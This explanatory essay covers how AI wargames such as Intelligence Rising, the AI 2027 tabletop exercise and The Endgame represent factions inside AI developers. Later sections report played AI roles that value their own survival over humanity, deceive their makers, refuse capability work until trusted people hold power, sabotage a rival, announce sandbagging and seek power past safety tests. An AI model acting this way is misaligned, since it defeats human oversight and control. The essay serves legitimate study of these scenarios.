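# How AI wargames represent the factions inside an AI developer

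## What is an AI wargame, and what does it mean to play a company as one actor?

A wargame is an exercise in which people play decision-makers and their choices change how a scenario unfolds. It began as army training. In the 1820s two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for a game they called Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), and over the next two centuries most armed forces adopted the idea. Businesses, emergency services and universities now run wargames too, many of which don't involve combat.

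An AI wargame is a wargame about advanced artificial intelligence. Some players represent governments, and others represent developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (also called "labs"). Together they play through several imagined years in which AI grows far more powerful, deciding what to build, what to release and whom to trust. The designer makes an early choice, which the players may never notice, about whether to represent an AI company as one player with one set of goals or as several people, perhaps a chief executive and a head of safety, who want different things and can get in each other's way.

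### How an exercise runs

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials of a wargame: players make decisions, friction makes those decisions hard, and players have to respond to the consequences. Friction can come from an opponent, a shortage of money, negotiation between players with different goals, or information that only some players have.

A facilitator runs the exercise, narrating events and ruling on what happens. Before play starts, the facilitator gives each player a role card, a written brief with that role's goals, powers, private information and limits. Play then goes in rounds. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes games of four to eight rounds, each standing for one or two years. Players negotiate, then choose private actions, such as a secret research programme or an attempt to steal a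 rival's code, which they disclose only to the facilitator. Everyone can see public actions, such as a product launch or a new law. The facilitator works out how these actions have changed the world and opens the next round with a "world update", similar to a news bulletin.

Adjudication means deciding the result of a player's action. Suppose a company tries to hire away a rival's best researchers. Under rigid adjudication, a fixed rule settles the result, such as success on a roll of four or more. Under free adjudication, the facilitator decides from professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rule but lets the facilitator overrule it, and consensual adjudication leaves the result to the shared opinion of the players and the facilitator. These categories come from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). Epstein's *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes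 another method, in which every participant estimates the odds of success independently, all reveal their numbers at once, and a small group takes the median so that one extreme guess cannot skew the result.

The facilitator therefore has a great deal of power. Epstein cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player in any game because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. If no player in an exercise speaks for a developer's safety team, the team resists only when a rule or the facilitator has it do so.

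The debrief follows the last round. The facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden, and the players compare the outcome with their roles' goals and say where they disagreed with a ruling. Avin and colleagues regard this as a crucial check on the facilitator's own biases and gaps in knowledge. For *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) questioned 16 experts on crisis exercises in three rounds. The experts identified 40 features of an exercise in the first round and reached consensus on 29 of them after two more. They agreed that good debriefing, clear objectives and good facilitation were critically important.

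### Length and purpose

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts wargames by size. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, participants read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why. Their choices usually don't affect what comes next, so by NATO's three essentials this is hardly a wargame. In a tabletop exercise, people play by discussion around a table, typically for a few hours, and one facilitator can often manage it alone. A full-scale wargame runs for several days, sometimes more than a week. It can take a year to plan, and it often needs note-takers and a white cell, a group whose only job is adjudication.

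The word "tabletop" means different things in different professions. *Types of Training and Exercises*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, describes a tabletop exercise as a relaxed discussion of existing plans, with no time pressure and very little simulation, and a "full-scale exercise" as one that moves real people and equipment. AI wargames also use the word "tabletop", but they have rival players, and the players' moves have consequences.

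A wargame's purpose matters as much as its length. The UK Ministry of Defence separates "learning" games, which let players practise making decisions, from "discovery" games, which produce information for somebody else. The two overlap in practice, but the ministry's handbook repeats Francis McHugh's advice, from a 1966 US Naval War College manual, to pick one as the main aim. A discovery game needs a research question and a plan for recording what players do and why. Even then, NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that no two games are alike, and that a wargame can suggest possible outcomes but not show which are likely.

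Designers can reasonably represent the same company differently in a learning game and a discovery game. In a learning game, giving the safety team its own player can be worthwhile because it makes people feel how hard it is to carry an objection up a hierarchy. In a discovery game, including that player makes a claim about how real companies behave, and someone has to defend that claim. Testing whether the extra player changes anything would require what Gruetzemacher and colleagues, following the researcher Elizabeth Bartels, call an "alternative conditions" game, in which designers vary the setting of a decision and compare what people do.

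### One decision, played two ways

A single-actor lab is a developer played as one decision-maker, even if several people share the role. A split lab is a developer whose internal groups are played as separate roles with their own goals, information or powers.

The chief executive (CEO) runs the company from day to day, and the board of directors supervises the CEO and can usually remove them. The safety team tests models for dangerous behaviour and works to prevent it. The employees are the wider workforce, especially the researchers and engineers who build the models.

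*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as the act of releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. Suppose a developer has a finished model that its testers distrust, because it behaves well in tests but seems to recognise when it is being tested. A rival will probably release something comparable within a month.

In a game that treats the company as one actor, three players share its role and read the same card, which mentions the testers' doubts. One wants to wait, but the other two point to the rival. After five minutes they write down one action, "release with extra monitoring", and the facilitator rules on how the public and the rival respond. The players can take the testers' doubts into account, but the testers can't act on their own because nobody plays them.

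In a split lab, the player with the safety role holds the test results and the CEO's player has only a summary. The CEO's card says that investors expect a launch this quarter. A third player, on the board, knows about neither the results nor the investors. The safety lead can press the CEO in private, go over the CEO's head to the board, or stay quiet and keep some influence for a worse case later. The board member may or may not think to ask the right question. The company might still release with extra monitoring, as before, but the players would have far more to explain in the debrief.

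Three people who share one card, one budget and one action per round are still a single actor, even if they disagree. A designer can also represent opposition inside a single-actor lab without adding players, by using a dice roll or score known as an internal check. In the example, the lone company player would have to roll well for the release to go ahead.

### Allison's three accounts of a crisis

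Political scientists argued over whether to treat a government as one actor long before AI wargames existed. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba, and the United States responded with a naval blockade. Most explanations of the crisis were based on what "the Soviet Union" or "the United States" wanted. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) objected that neither government was a single decision-maker, and explained the blockade in three different ways.

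Allison's Model I, the rational actor, treats a nation as one agent with one set of goals and one estimate of each option's consequences. An analyst using it explains an act by finding the goal that made it a reasonable choice. Model II, organisational process, treats the act as the output of large organisations following standard procedures, so the best guide to what they do today is what they did yesterday. Model III, governmental politics, treats the act as the result of bargaining among officials with unequal power and conflicting aims, which may be a result none of them intended.

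Allison illustrates the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that one player is trying to win. But the pieces might belong to a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own set by routine. Or several players might share power over the pieces and bargain over every move. Their office politics could explain a move that makes no strategic sense, such as one by a black rook that helps to lose a black knight but leaves the rook as chief guardian of the "palace" on that side of the board.

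The three accounts lead an analyst to look for different evidence about the release of the distrusted model. Under Model I, the analyst asks what the company stood to gain, and infers from the release that it judged the lead worth the risk. Under Model II, the analyst asks which tests the release procedure required, what result would have stopped the launch, and whether the procedure had any way to take "the testers have a bad feeling" into account. Some developers publish such procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the model's deployment "must be restricted" if the company cannot reach a necessary level of protection, and a board of four named officers oversees the process. Under Model III, the analyst asks who took part in the decision, what each of them could threaten, and what the head of safety got in return for giving way.

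The three accounts also suggest different game designs, though Allison was not writing about games. Under Model I, one player represents the company, while under Model III, several do. Model II needs no extra players, but it does need a rule that binds whoever plays the company, such as a mandatory round of testing. Adding players is therefore only one way to represent a company's internal workings, and it captures bargaining better than routine.

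The theory may not transfer fully from governments to firms. Allison confined the 1968 argument to foreign affairs, remarking only that similar models exist for other areas of government policy. Hood (2020), in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, reports that the revised edition of Allison's book on the crisis, written with Philip Zelikow, also applies the analysis inside organisations that face unpredictable environments and crises, with the military as the example. A fast-moving AI company seems to fit that description. But a company may be closer to a single actor than a government is, since a chief executive can often dismiss the people who disagree.

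### The case for one actor, and the case against

Allison criticised this simplification but also gave its standard defence, which is that treating a nation as a rational individual is a "productive shorthand" that makes unwieldy complexity manageable. In a wargame about whether two countries and four companies can agree to slow down, a quarrel inside one of the companies takes time and attention away from the main question. There is also no obvious place to stop dividing actors into factions. Governments have factions too, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that nobody controls frontier AI from a single centre, because the chain extends from the model to computing power, applications and deployment. If a designer splits one company and leaves every other actor whole, the game oddly implies that only that company has internal disagreements.

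Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, add a more theoretical defence of the single actor. They think Model I is much too simple, but that Model III is in some ways too complex to yield many testable predictions. They also show that a single actor that is unsure of its rivals' abilities and motives, or that reasons imperfectly, behaves in ways that Allison's version of Model I misses. Some of what looks like internal conflict in a company may be uncertainty, which one player with an incomplete role card can act out.

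Allison, however, complains that the shorthand "obscures as well as reveals". Playing a lab as a single actor gives the player smoother control than real executives have. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, and the ousted leadership then returned to power. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law-review article, likens these events to a film. When the company has only one seat in the game, nothing like this can happen unless the facilitator invents it.

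Less visible failures may matter more. The UK Ministry of Defence describes how FMC Corporation, an armoured-vehicle maker, commissioned a wargame on a possible merger. The team kept concluding that a different partner would be better, and the head of the company, a forceful personality, kept sending them back to think again. When he was finally convinced, he asked why nobody had told him it was such a dumb idea. An employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss." Anyone who had modelled FMC as one rational actor would have attributed to the company a judgement that many of its people did not share. The testers in the deployment example could also have doubts that never reach the person who decides.

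Bendor and Hammond offer a useful test for deciding which case applies. They point out that an analyst who replaces one actor with several must say whether they all want the same thing. If the testers and the CEO both want a safe and successful product and only know different things, the problem is one of communication, and a designer could represent much of it with one seat and a card that leaves out some of what the testers know. If the testers would act against the CEO's wishes, they are a faction, a group that wants something different and has some means to pursue it. The argument for a second seat is then much stronger, because one player cannot easily want two opposed things.

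## Which groups inside an AI developer do existing exercises put in play?

Published AI wargames usually represent a company only through its chief executive, or a team playing that role, though a few include slightly more of the company.

Intelligence Rising, described by Avin and colleagues and later by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, has the longest published record. Its designers have handled companies in three ways.

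### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried a role-play about the future of AI with Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the game *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years, Avin and others ran free-form versions for groups of 3 to 70.

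In the free-form games, players mostly chose their own roles and could try anything they could think of in the time available. Sometimes the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand to develop the role. Players had to pursue their role's goals while keeping real-world constraints in mind, without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten of a player's actions was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

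This format allowed a group to fill an AI company with rival factions but didn't encourage it. Avin and colleagues sort the corporate roles they tried by country and industry (technology, robotics, weapons, health) but not by job, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone ever played a head of safety or a board member. In one game in Cambridge, the three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and no one represented a company.

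In late summer 2019, a five-day design workshop turned this into a game with fixed rules and a fixed cast of eight players. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese technology company Tencent each had a CEO and a head of the company's AI lab. The US government had a president and a secretary of defense, and the Chinese government had a president and a minister of national defense. Each player got one information sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

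This is the only design described here in which two people from the same company clearly hold different jobs. The designers wanted to explore, among other questions, how corporations balance risky basic research against products that make money sooner. A CEO and a head of research are the obvious people to argue about this, so the designers seem to have split the company between research and revenue. Neither role specifically represents safety, although a player in either one could argue for it.

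Players in the same company shared one pool of resources. Each turn, an organisation had a limited number of units of "AI talent", meaning researchers, to divide between inventing new technologies and turning existing ones into products and capabilities. It could do this openly or in secret. The facilitator then rolled one die per unit to see whether the project succeeded. Suppose Alphabet has six units, and the CEO wants all six on a product while the head of the lab wants four of them on basic research. Avin and colleagues give no rule for settling the disagreement. The two players have to talk it out, and if they can't agree, presumably the facilitator steps in. So the published design gives the head of the lab a separate identity, and possibly separate goals, but no power that the CEO lacks.

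By the time Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, they described a contest between four teams, two states and two technology companies. Their list of the game's key features does not include named characters. Teams usually had two or three people and sessions 8 to 12, although games at conferences drew 20 to 60.

In each turn a team agrees on two "policy actions", which can be almost anything, such as lobbying a government, hacking a rival or proposing a treaty. It also decides where its researchers will work. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have picked, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Four numbers track each team's strength: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. The limit of two actions is meant to keep a team from responding to everything.

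Intelligence Rising's introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe a game of four to six rounds, each lasting about half an hour. At least one of a team's two actions must be public, which is stricter than the version Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, where teams could choose to keep their policy actions or their research secret. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success.

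The slides' rules for winning matter most for the question of factions. A team wins if one of its four numbers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing a "transformative" technology, meaning either a single goal-driven AI system or a broad set of advanced AI services. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

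All of these conditions apply to whole teams. A player who thinks the company is being reckless can't win while the company loses, and can only argue, because individual players have no private information, budget or actions. Under these rules the lab is still a single actor, even though CSER's description of the players as CEOs "and their executive teams" suggests a divided company.

This version represents safety work as technologies that company teams can choose to develop. They appear in the game's technology tree, a chart of what players must invent before they can invent something else, and each team decides whether to assign researchers to them. When a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. If two companies build it in the same turn, each rolls separately. Facilitators have differed slightly in how they determine the degree of safety.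 The roll represents how the technology behaves rather than resistance from the people who tested it, so it isn't an internal check in the sense used here.

Employees get similar treatment. They are the "talent", which produces the dice that decide whether research works, and rivals can spend actions on luring them away. But they can't refuse a project, sign an open letter or leak a document unless the facilitator adds that to the story. Treating the workforce as a resource is a reasonable way to model competition for researchers but a poor way to model dissent.

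During the pandemic the designers moved the game online, cut the technology tree to two lanes, wrote down the victory conditions and added predefined "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players can try to reduce. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which draws on research on governing the most advanced AI. As described, none of these changes adds a role inside a company.

The most recent account is Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). By then the companies in the game were ones such as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a session took four to five hours. The standard game still typically had four teams. When more people turned up, the organisers added another company rather than giving the existing ones a board or a safety team. That's probably the right priority for a game about a race between companies and countries.

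Free-form play is still available. CSER lists five versions of the tool, including a free-form role-play for large groups and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. In either, a group could choose to play out a fight inside a company.

### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. It also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours, works for 8 to 14 people, and has been run more than 30 times. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that is better at coding than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose that moment because they regard it as the last point in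 the scenario that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction.

The page has no list of roles, and the project does not appear to have published a complete one elsewhere, so identifying the roles inside the company depends on partial accounts.

*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the organisers' post seeking someone to build an online version, describes people taking roles "like POTUS, China, or the frontier AI company CEO" (POTUS is the US president). The CEO is therefore a role, but the examples include no one else from the company.

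Another account comes from a player, the AI researcher Steven Adler, who describes a session with a dozen people and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. Two people played the US president and the president's chief of staff, one man represented the entire "AI safety ecosystem", and Adler played the AI itself. His description doesn't cover the other eight roles. One was very likely a company CEO, and there might also have been a safety lead or a board member.

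The third is an advertisement for the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Players take the parts of the American government and China, as well as the AI systems, journalists and the public. The remaining part is a top AI developer, which the advertisement defines as "its leadership and its safety team". This is the only explicit mention of a company's own safety team in the exercises covered here, and it is ambiguous. If the leadership and the safety team are two players, this is a split lab, in which a safety lead could confront a CEO. If one player covers both, it is a single-actor lab whose role description includes a safety team.

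The Montréal session differs from the organisers' description in other ways. It starts in January 2028, and each turn of about 30 minutes covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. Local hosts evidently adapt the exercise, so the split may be a Montréal choice as easily as a standard feature.

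Based on the available accounts, the CEO has a seat in these exercises, and the company's safety team has at most a shared seat in some sessions. No account mentions a board or the employees.

The "AI safety ecosystem" role covers people inside and outside the company, so it shouldn't be counted as a company safety team. An in-house safety lead can see test results before a model comes out, but works for the person they may need to oppose. Someone at an outside nonprofit can talk to journalists and lobby politicians without fear of being fired, but may learn about a dangerous model only after its release. A single player representing the whole ecosystem has to keep deciding which of these people to be. If the facilitator is generous, that player gets both the insider's knowledge and the outsider's freedom, which few real people have. If the facilitator treats the ecosystem as outsiders, only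 the CEO is left inside the company to raise the alarm.

### The Endgame and No Man's Land

The Endgame is a larger game by D. Scott Phoenix, with about 40 players. The fullest account of its rules is *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who took part in a test session in Berkeley. (A megagame is a wargame for several dozen people.) Teams of three play OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" (investors), "The Public" and "The AI".

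The game lasts three rounds, and the players' actions have no fixed limits or costs. If the OpenAI players want to release a new model, they can declare it, and the facilitator decides what follows. A commenter on the post who had played both games said The Endgame took an hour and a half and the AI Futures exercise more than six hours, much longer than the organisers' figure.

Nobody in an Endgame trio has a particular job. The game designer thought this was wrong and proposed a successor in which every player at a company has a fixed role. The CEO would divide the company's resources, a chief technology officer would train new models, and a chief operating officer would deal with other companies. Investors would play as individuals and buy stakes that give them some control over a company.

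This was a plan that the designer hoped to test in 2026, but it's the most detailed published idea for dividing up an AI company. The three officers would have separate powers, which meets part of the definition of a split lab, but nothing in the proposal gives them opposed goals. All three want the company to make money, and they handle different parts of the job, so any friction between them will mostly be about coordination. The investors look like a better source of conflict, because they could own part of a company and want something its CEO doesn't. In a real company, much of that pressure would reach the CEO through the board, but nobody plays the board in this proposal. The designer thought that having participants play AI safety nonprofits would be too self-referential, and suggested that the facilitators play them instead.

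*No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, instead gives each of its eight players a named character with a biography. One is Alexander or Alexandra Williamson, CEO of a company called BoldPrecision, whose card covers their Silicon Valley connections, their former employer and the opening they now see in AI.

Each AI company in the game appears as one such chief executive. Unlike the team rules of Intelligence Rising, a card like this can give a player personal motives that differ from the firm's interests, so a CEO might pursue an old ambition at the company's expense. The lab is still a single actor, though, because the game represents no one else at BoldPrecision.

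### RAND's exercises, which split the government

RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US government, has built a series of exercises called Day After AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who work out security advice for the president. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them as they diagnose a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action.

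The government is properly split here, with each player speaking for a different part of it, and the exercise consists of getting them to agree on a recommendation. No one plays the developer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which the players form this same committee. A companion RAND report covers six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, where the AI company appears only in the scenario text. In the first turn the players learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year. In the second they hear that a leading American AI company has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI, and wants direct government support.

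The players receive the company's request as a given. They can discuss whether to believe it, but they can't find out through play whether the company's researchers believe it or whether its board approved it, because nobody plays the researchers or the board. A designer could write an internal dispute into the briefing, but the players couldn't change how it went.

RAND has since used a similar approach in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national cabinet. Here too the developer appears only in the scenario, and the cabinet depends on what the company chooses to tell it.

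It makes sense that these exercises leave out the company, because RAND wants to know how governments should prepare and its participants are officials. But designers in general have been more willing to divide governments into separate roles than to divide companies. The AI Futures session that Adler describes had both a president and a chief of staff, and the eight-player version of Intelligence Rising is the only design here that clearly gives companies as many separate roles as governments. This may be partly because players know governments better. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what a technology CEO or the head of an AI lab does.

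### The designs side by side

In the table, "seats" means human players per AI company, and a dash marks a detail that isn't established.

| Exercise | Seats per company | Roles inside the company | Who decides for the company | Secret actions | Length | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, free-form (from 2017) | Varied | Whatever players chose | The players concerned | Yes | 4–8 turns | 3–70 |
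| Intelligence Rising, eight-player (2019) | 2 | CEO, head of AI lab | No published rule | Yes | – | 8 |
| Intelligence Rising, four teams (from 2020) | Usually 2–3 | None fixed | The team, jointly | Yes, with limits | 4–5 hours | Usually 8–12 |
| AI Futures exercise | At least 1 | CEO; safety team in one listing | – | – | 3–4 hours | 8–14 |
| The Endgame | 3 | None fixed | The trio, jointly | – | 3 rounds, about 1.5 hours | About 40 |
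| No Man's Land | 1 | CEO | The CEO | – | – | 8 |
| RAND's exercises | 0 | None | The scenario's writers | – | – | 15–20 in Europe |

Of the four groups that could pull a developer in different directions, only the CEO regularly has a role. The eight-player Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures exercise and No Man's Land each include an explicit CEO role, and in the team games the players in effect make the CEO's decisions together.

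None of the designs covered here gives a human player a seat on a company's board. That's odd, because the best-known power struggle at an AI developer, at OpenAI in 2023, began with its board. A simulation called *Wargames* re-creates the five days of that struggle, but with AI agents in the roles. Only the Montréal listing mentions a company safety team, and it's unclear whether that team has its own player. Ordinary employees never appear as a role. The closest role is the head of an AI lab, a senior manager whose interests may be nearer to the CEO's than to the engineers'.

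These gaps apply to the standard casts. None of the fixed designs is known to include a CEO, a board member and a safety lead in the same game, though a free-form group may well have had someone play the board without recording it.

### Separating the AI from its maker

In the AI Futures exercise and The Endgame, the AI has its own human players, separate from the company that built it. This does not split the company itself into factions, though it can look that way.

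In the AI Futures version, Adler explains, the AI's player rolls dice before play begins to determine what the AI values, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably want what their developers intend. Adler's roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. The AI grows more capable each round, including at training its successors.

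An AI player of this kind can deceive the CEO and exploit quarrels between the humans. This gives the company an internal opponent and lets participants explore whether a developer can control what it has built. It doesn't show whether people in the company can restrain one another. If the CEO wants to release a model that the testers distrust, the AI player may want the release even more than the CEO does, and still no player represents the testers.

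Designers who make this division also have to tell players what the AI's seat represents. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that some players in the test session of The Endgame weren't sure whether "The AI" was an independent superintelligence or a group of people misusing powerful models. If it was a group of people, they could be employees of the developer, and the AI's seat would then represent one of the developer's factions.

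## What has splitting the developer shown that a single company player did not?

Splitting the developer has so far shown very little that anyone has written down. Games that treat the company as a single actor have produced a fair amount of evidence about how companies behave towards governments and rivals. The evidence from games that divide the company consists of one sentence in a conference paper and a few players' recollections, and for some of those sessions it isn't clear how many people played the company.

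### What company teams did in Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games, which took almost 200 hours to play. A specialist in elicitation, a structured way of drawing out what people know, questioned the three senior facilitators, who had also designed the game and coauthored the paper. Only 17 of the games had written records, so the findings about the other 26 rely on the facilitators' memory.

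Company teams stressed safety when they dealt with governments and often neglected it internally. A facilitator is well placed to notice this because they hear a team's promises and also see where it assigns its researchers, even when it does so secretly.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The rules partly explain this, because waiting gives a less careful rival another turn to finish first. A player on the US team in one online game complained afterwards that the game could end only with one team winning or everyone losing. That player had started by trying to build an international institution for safety research, and ended up backing a company's gamble on an AI that might have destroyed everyone.

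The same game seems to contain an exception. Once the China team had a commanding lead in cyber power, it chose to spend years validating safety procedures before fully deploying its AI. The game may not be one of the 43, or the facilitators may not have counted the delay because China no longer had a serious competitor. If they left it out for that reason, the finding is only that nobody delayed while a rival was close behind.

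Almost every game had some actor advocating for safety. In the four-team version, that actor is normally a whole team arguing with other teams, so the result is little evidence about an advocate inside a company, who would have to persuade a superior. The pattern may also reflect who chooses to play. The US player in the online game wondered afterwards whether they had played a realistic administration or an altruist who had infiltrated one, and admitted to switching between the two.

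Two or three people played each company together, and their arguments about autonomous weapons sometimes led it to turn the government down. This is evidence that a company in a wargame can have internal conflict without separate roles. But the teammates all had the same information and an equal say, and none of them could fire the others. In a real company, the person who objects to building weapons might be an engineer whom nobody consulted.

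### What a single seat leaves out

An observer of these games can see that a company broke a promise, but not who inside the company objected, what that person knew, or whether they could have stopped it, because no such person exists in the game.

In the online game, for example, one person played Alphabet. For a while the company concentrated its research on safety and advertised itself as responsible, partly to attract more researchers. It signed an agreement among the major players to stop most research into more powerful AI, and pressed other technology companies to stop as well. Then the US team, alarmed by China's lead in cyber power, agreed to ignore it if Alphabet researched cyber weapons. Alphabet's player took the opportunity to research human-level decision-making instead, a step towards AGI. China responded by attacking the company's headquarters.

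The player later explained that Alphabet had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, so if somebody was going to build the technology, it had better be Alphabet. A chief executive could easily think this. In the game, the player could act on the argument without persuading anyone else at Alphabet, but a real company could hardly use its own research staff to break a treaty without many of them knowing.

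The player mainly regretted doing the research openly. The facilitator agreed that secrecy would have been more realistic, and thought Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project because its cyber capability was greater than the US government's. This reasoning addresses spying but not whether one of Alphabet's own researchers would have told someone about the project, which nothing in the rules prompts a facilitator to consider.

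### Alliances between heads of research

The one clear report of something a single company player could not have produced comes from the eight-player version of the game, in which each company had a CEO and a head of its AI lab. Avin and colleagues found that stable alliances could form between governments, between organisations, between a government and a company in the same country, and between "sub-roles" such as the heads of AI labs.

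They describe these as alliances within organisations, but each company in the eight-player game had only one lab head, so two heads who allied must have worked for different companies. If the example comes from that game, the heads of research at an American company, Alphabet, and a Chinese one, Tencent, formed an alliance, conceivably without their CEOs. In the later four-team version, Alphabet and Tencent can still cooperate, but only as whole companies.

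Avin and colleagues don't report what the heads of research agreed, whether their CEOs knew, or whether the alliance changed the outcome. The agreement could have been to share safety research, or to leave and found an organisation together, since some players were happy to set up new organisations mid-game. Avin and colleagues call the number of games with this version "small", and they can't have had long to run them, because the paper appeared in February 2020, only months after the design workshop. The 30 or more events that the paper mentions mostly used the earlier free-form format.

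That format left even less evidence about company politics. Avin and colleagues list 21 topics that came up at least once in free-form play, from espionage to AI and religion. The closest to a conflict inside a company is staff poaching. They say the list is incomplete and that the format made patterns hard to find.

Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. Separate roles could matter in a similar way with the distrusted model described earlier. A CEO and a head of safety might read the same ambiguous test report and honestly disagree about what it means, before either tries to bargain. Three players who share a role card are less likely to read the report differently. This argument rests on other people's experiments, though, and Avin and colleagues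 don't report seeing such a disagreement between a CEO and a head of research.

### Power struggles in the AI Futures exercise

Players of the AI Futures exercise have described a session in which a power struggle broke out at an American AI developer. It mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. One of the AI's goals was to follow its developer's written rules, and the players used the rules OpenAI has published. The AI therefore put principles such as human rights ahead of the system prompt. Within those limits, whoever wrote the prompt could direct an enormous AI workforce.

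A single company player would not have discovered this, because that player always controls the company's computers. It also suggests that a role card letting the board dismiss the CEO may not give the board much power if AI does most of the company's work and the CEO's allies still instruct the AI.

It is less clear how the struggle arose. It may have been a contest between two people with separate roles, or the facilitator may have introduced it. The player who described it did not say who had played what because of the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there or who said it. The rule lets officials and company staff play candidly, but it also tends to remove the details readers need to learn about factions.

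In another session, after the US administration had taken over the company, the American AI refused to do any more work on making AI more capable until people it trusted were in power. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. This is the closest thing to a staff revolt in these accounts. The AI could refuse because it had its own player, unlike the researchers in Intelligence Rising.

Separate players can also misread each other, which a single player can't do. In a game that one player described second-hand, the AI shared its makers' goals, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tested its abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability. They were horrified and assumed it was hostile. After the game, the AI's player said it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. The AI is not a faction of the company's staff,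 but a CEO and a safety lead with different information could misread each other just as easily.

Some reported failures inside companies needed no extra roles. In the session with the power struggle, the AI was seeking power within certain ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would not have committed. This is a failure of procedure, as in Allison's second model, and a facilitator can bring it out with one company player and a description of the tests. A separate safety lead might have distrusted the reassuring results or believed them like everyone else.

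### One seat for the safety community

There seems to be no published tally of what the single player representing the AI safety community has achieved in AI Futures games. The nearest evidence, from other roles that had opinions but little power, isn't encouraging.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that actors in Intelligence Rising with neither research capacity nor direct authority barely affected play. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a similar result in a game about animal welfare that its organisers adapted from the AI Futures exercise. In a three-hour session of four rounds, 19 players took roles that included governments, AI developers, meat producers and animal advocates. Moves by the great powers repeatedly overrode the advocates' efforts.

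Players in weak roles can also get bored and then act unpredictably. In The Endgame, according to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the three people playing "The Public" spent two rounds grumbling and being anxious, then tried to launch some sort of coup against the US government. The game ended before the coup was resolved. The designer had earlier removed the European Union as a role, apparently because its players had so little to do.

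One player's comparison of two AI Futures sessions suggests that it matters a lot which country's leaders care about safety. In the first, the US president's side was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and it led an international agreement to pause development. The humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent leadership, while the American companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AI won easily. China was ahead on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but it had nothing to offer the leading country, which didn't want to stop.

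If a government with China's resources failed in that position, one player speaking for researchers and charities would probably fail too. This evidence comes from only two sessions, though, and one of the exercise's organisers thought China could have played more aggressively. A head of safety who can only give advice might do no better than the outside advocates. But the findings about powerless roles don't apply to a head of safety who can hold up a release.

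### Observed, inferred and unreported

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw company teams behave recklessly in a competition. The game can't by itself show that real companies would do the same, because its designers already had a race in mind when they wrote the rules. Axios went further, writing that the game "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

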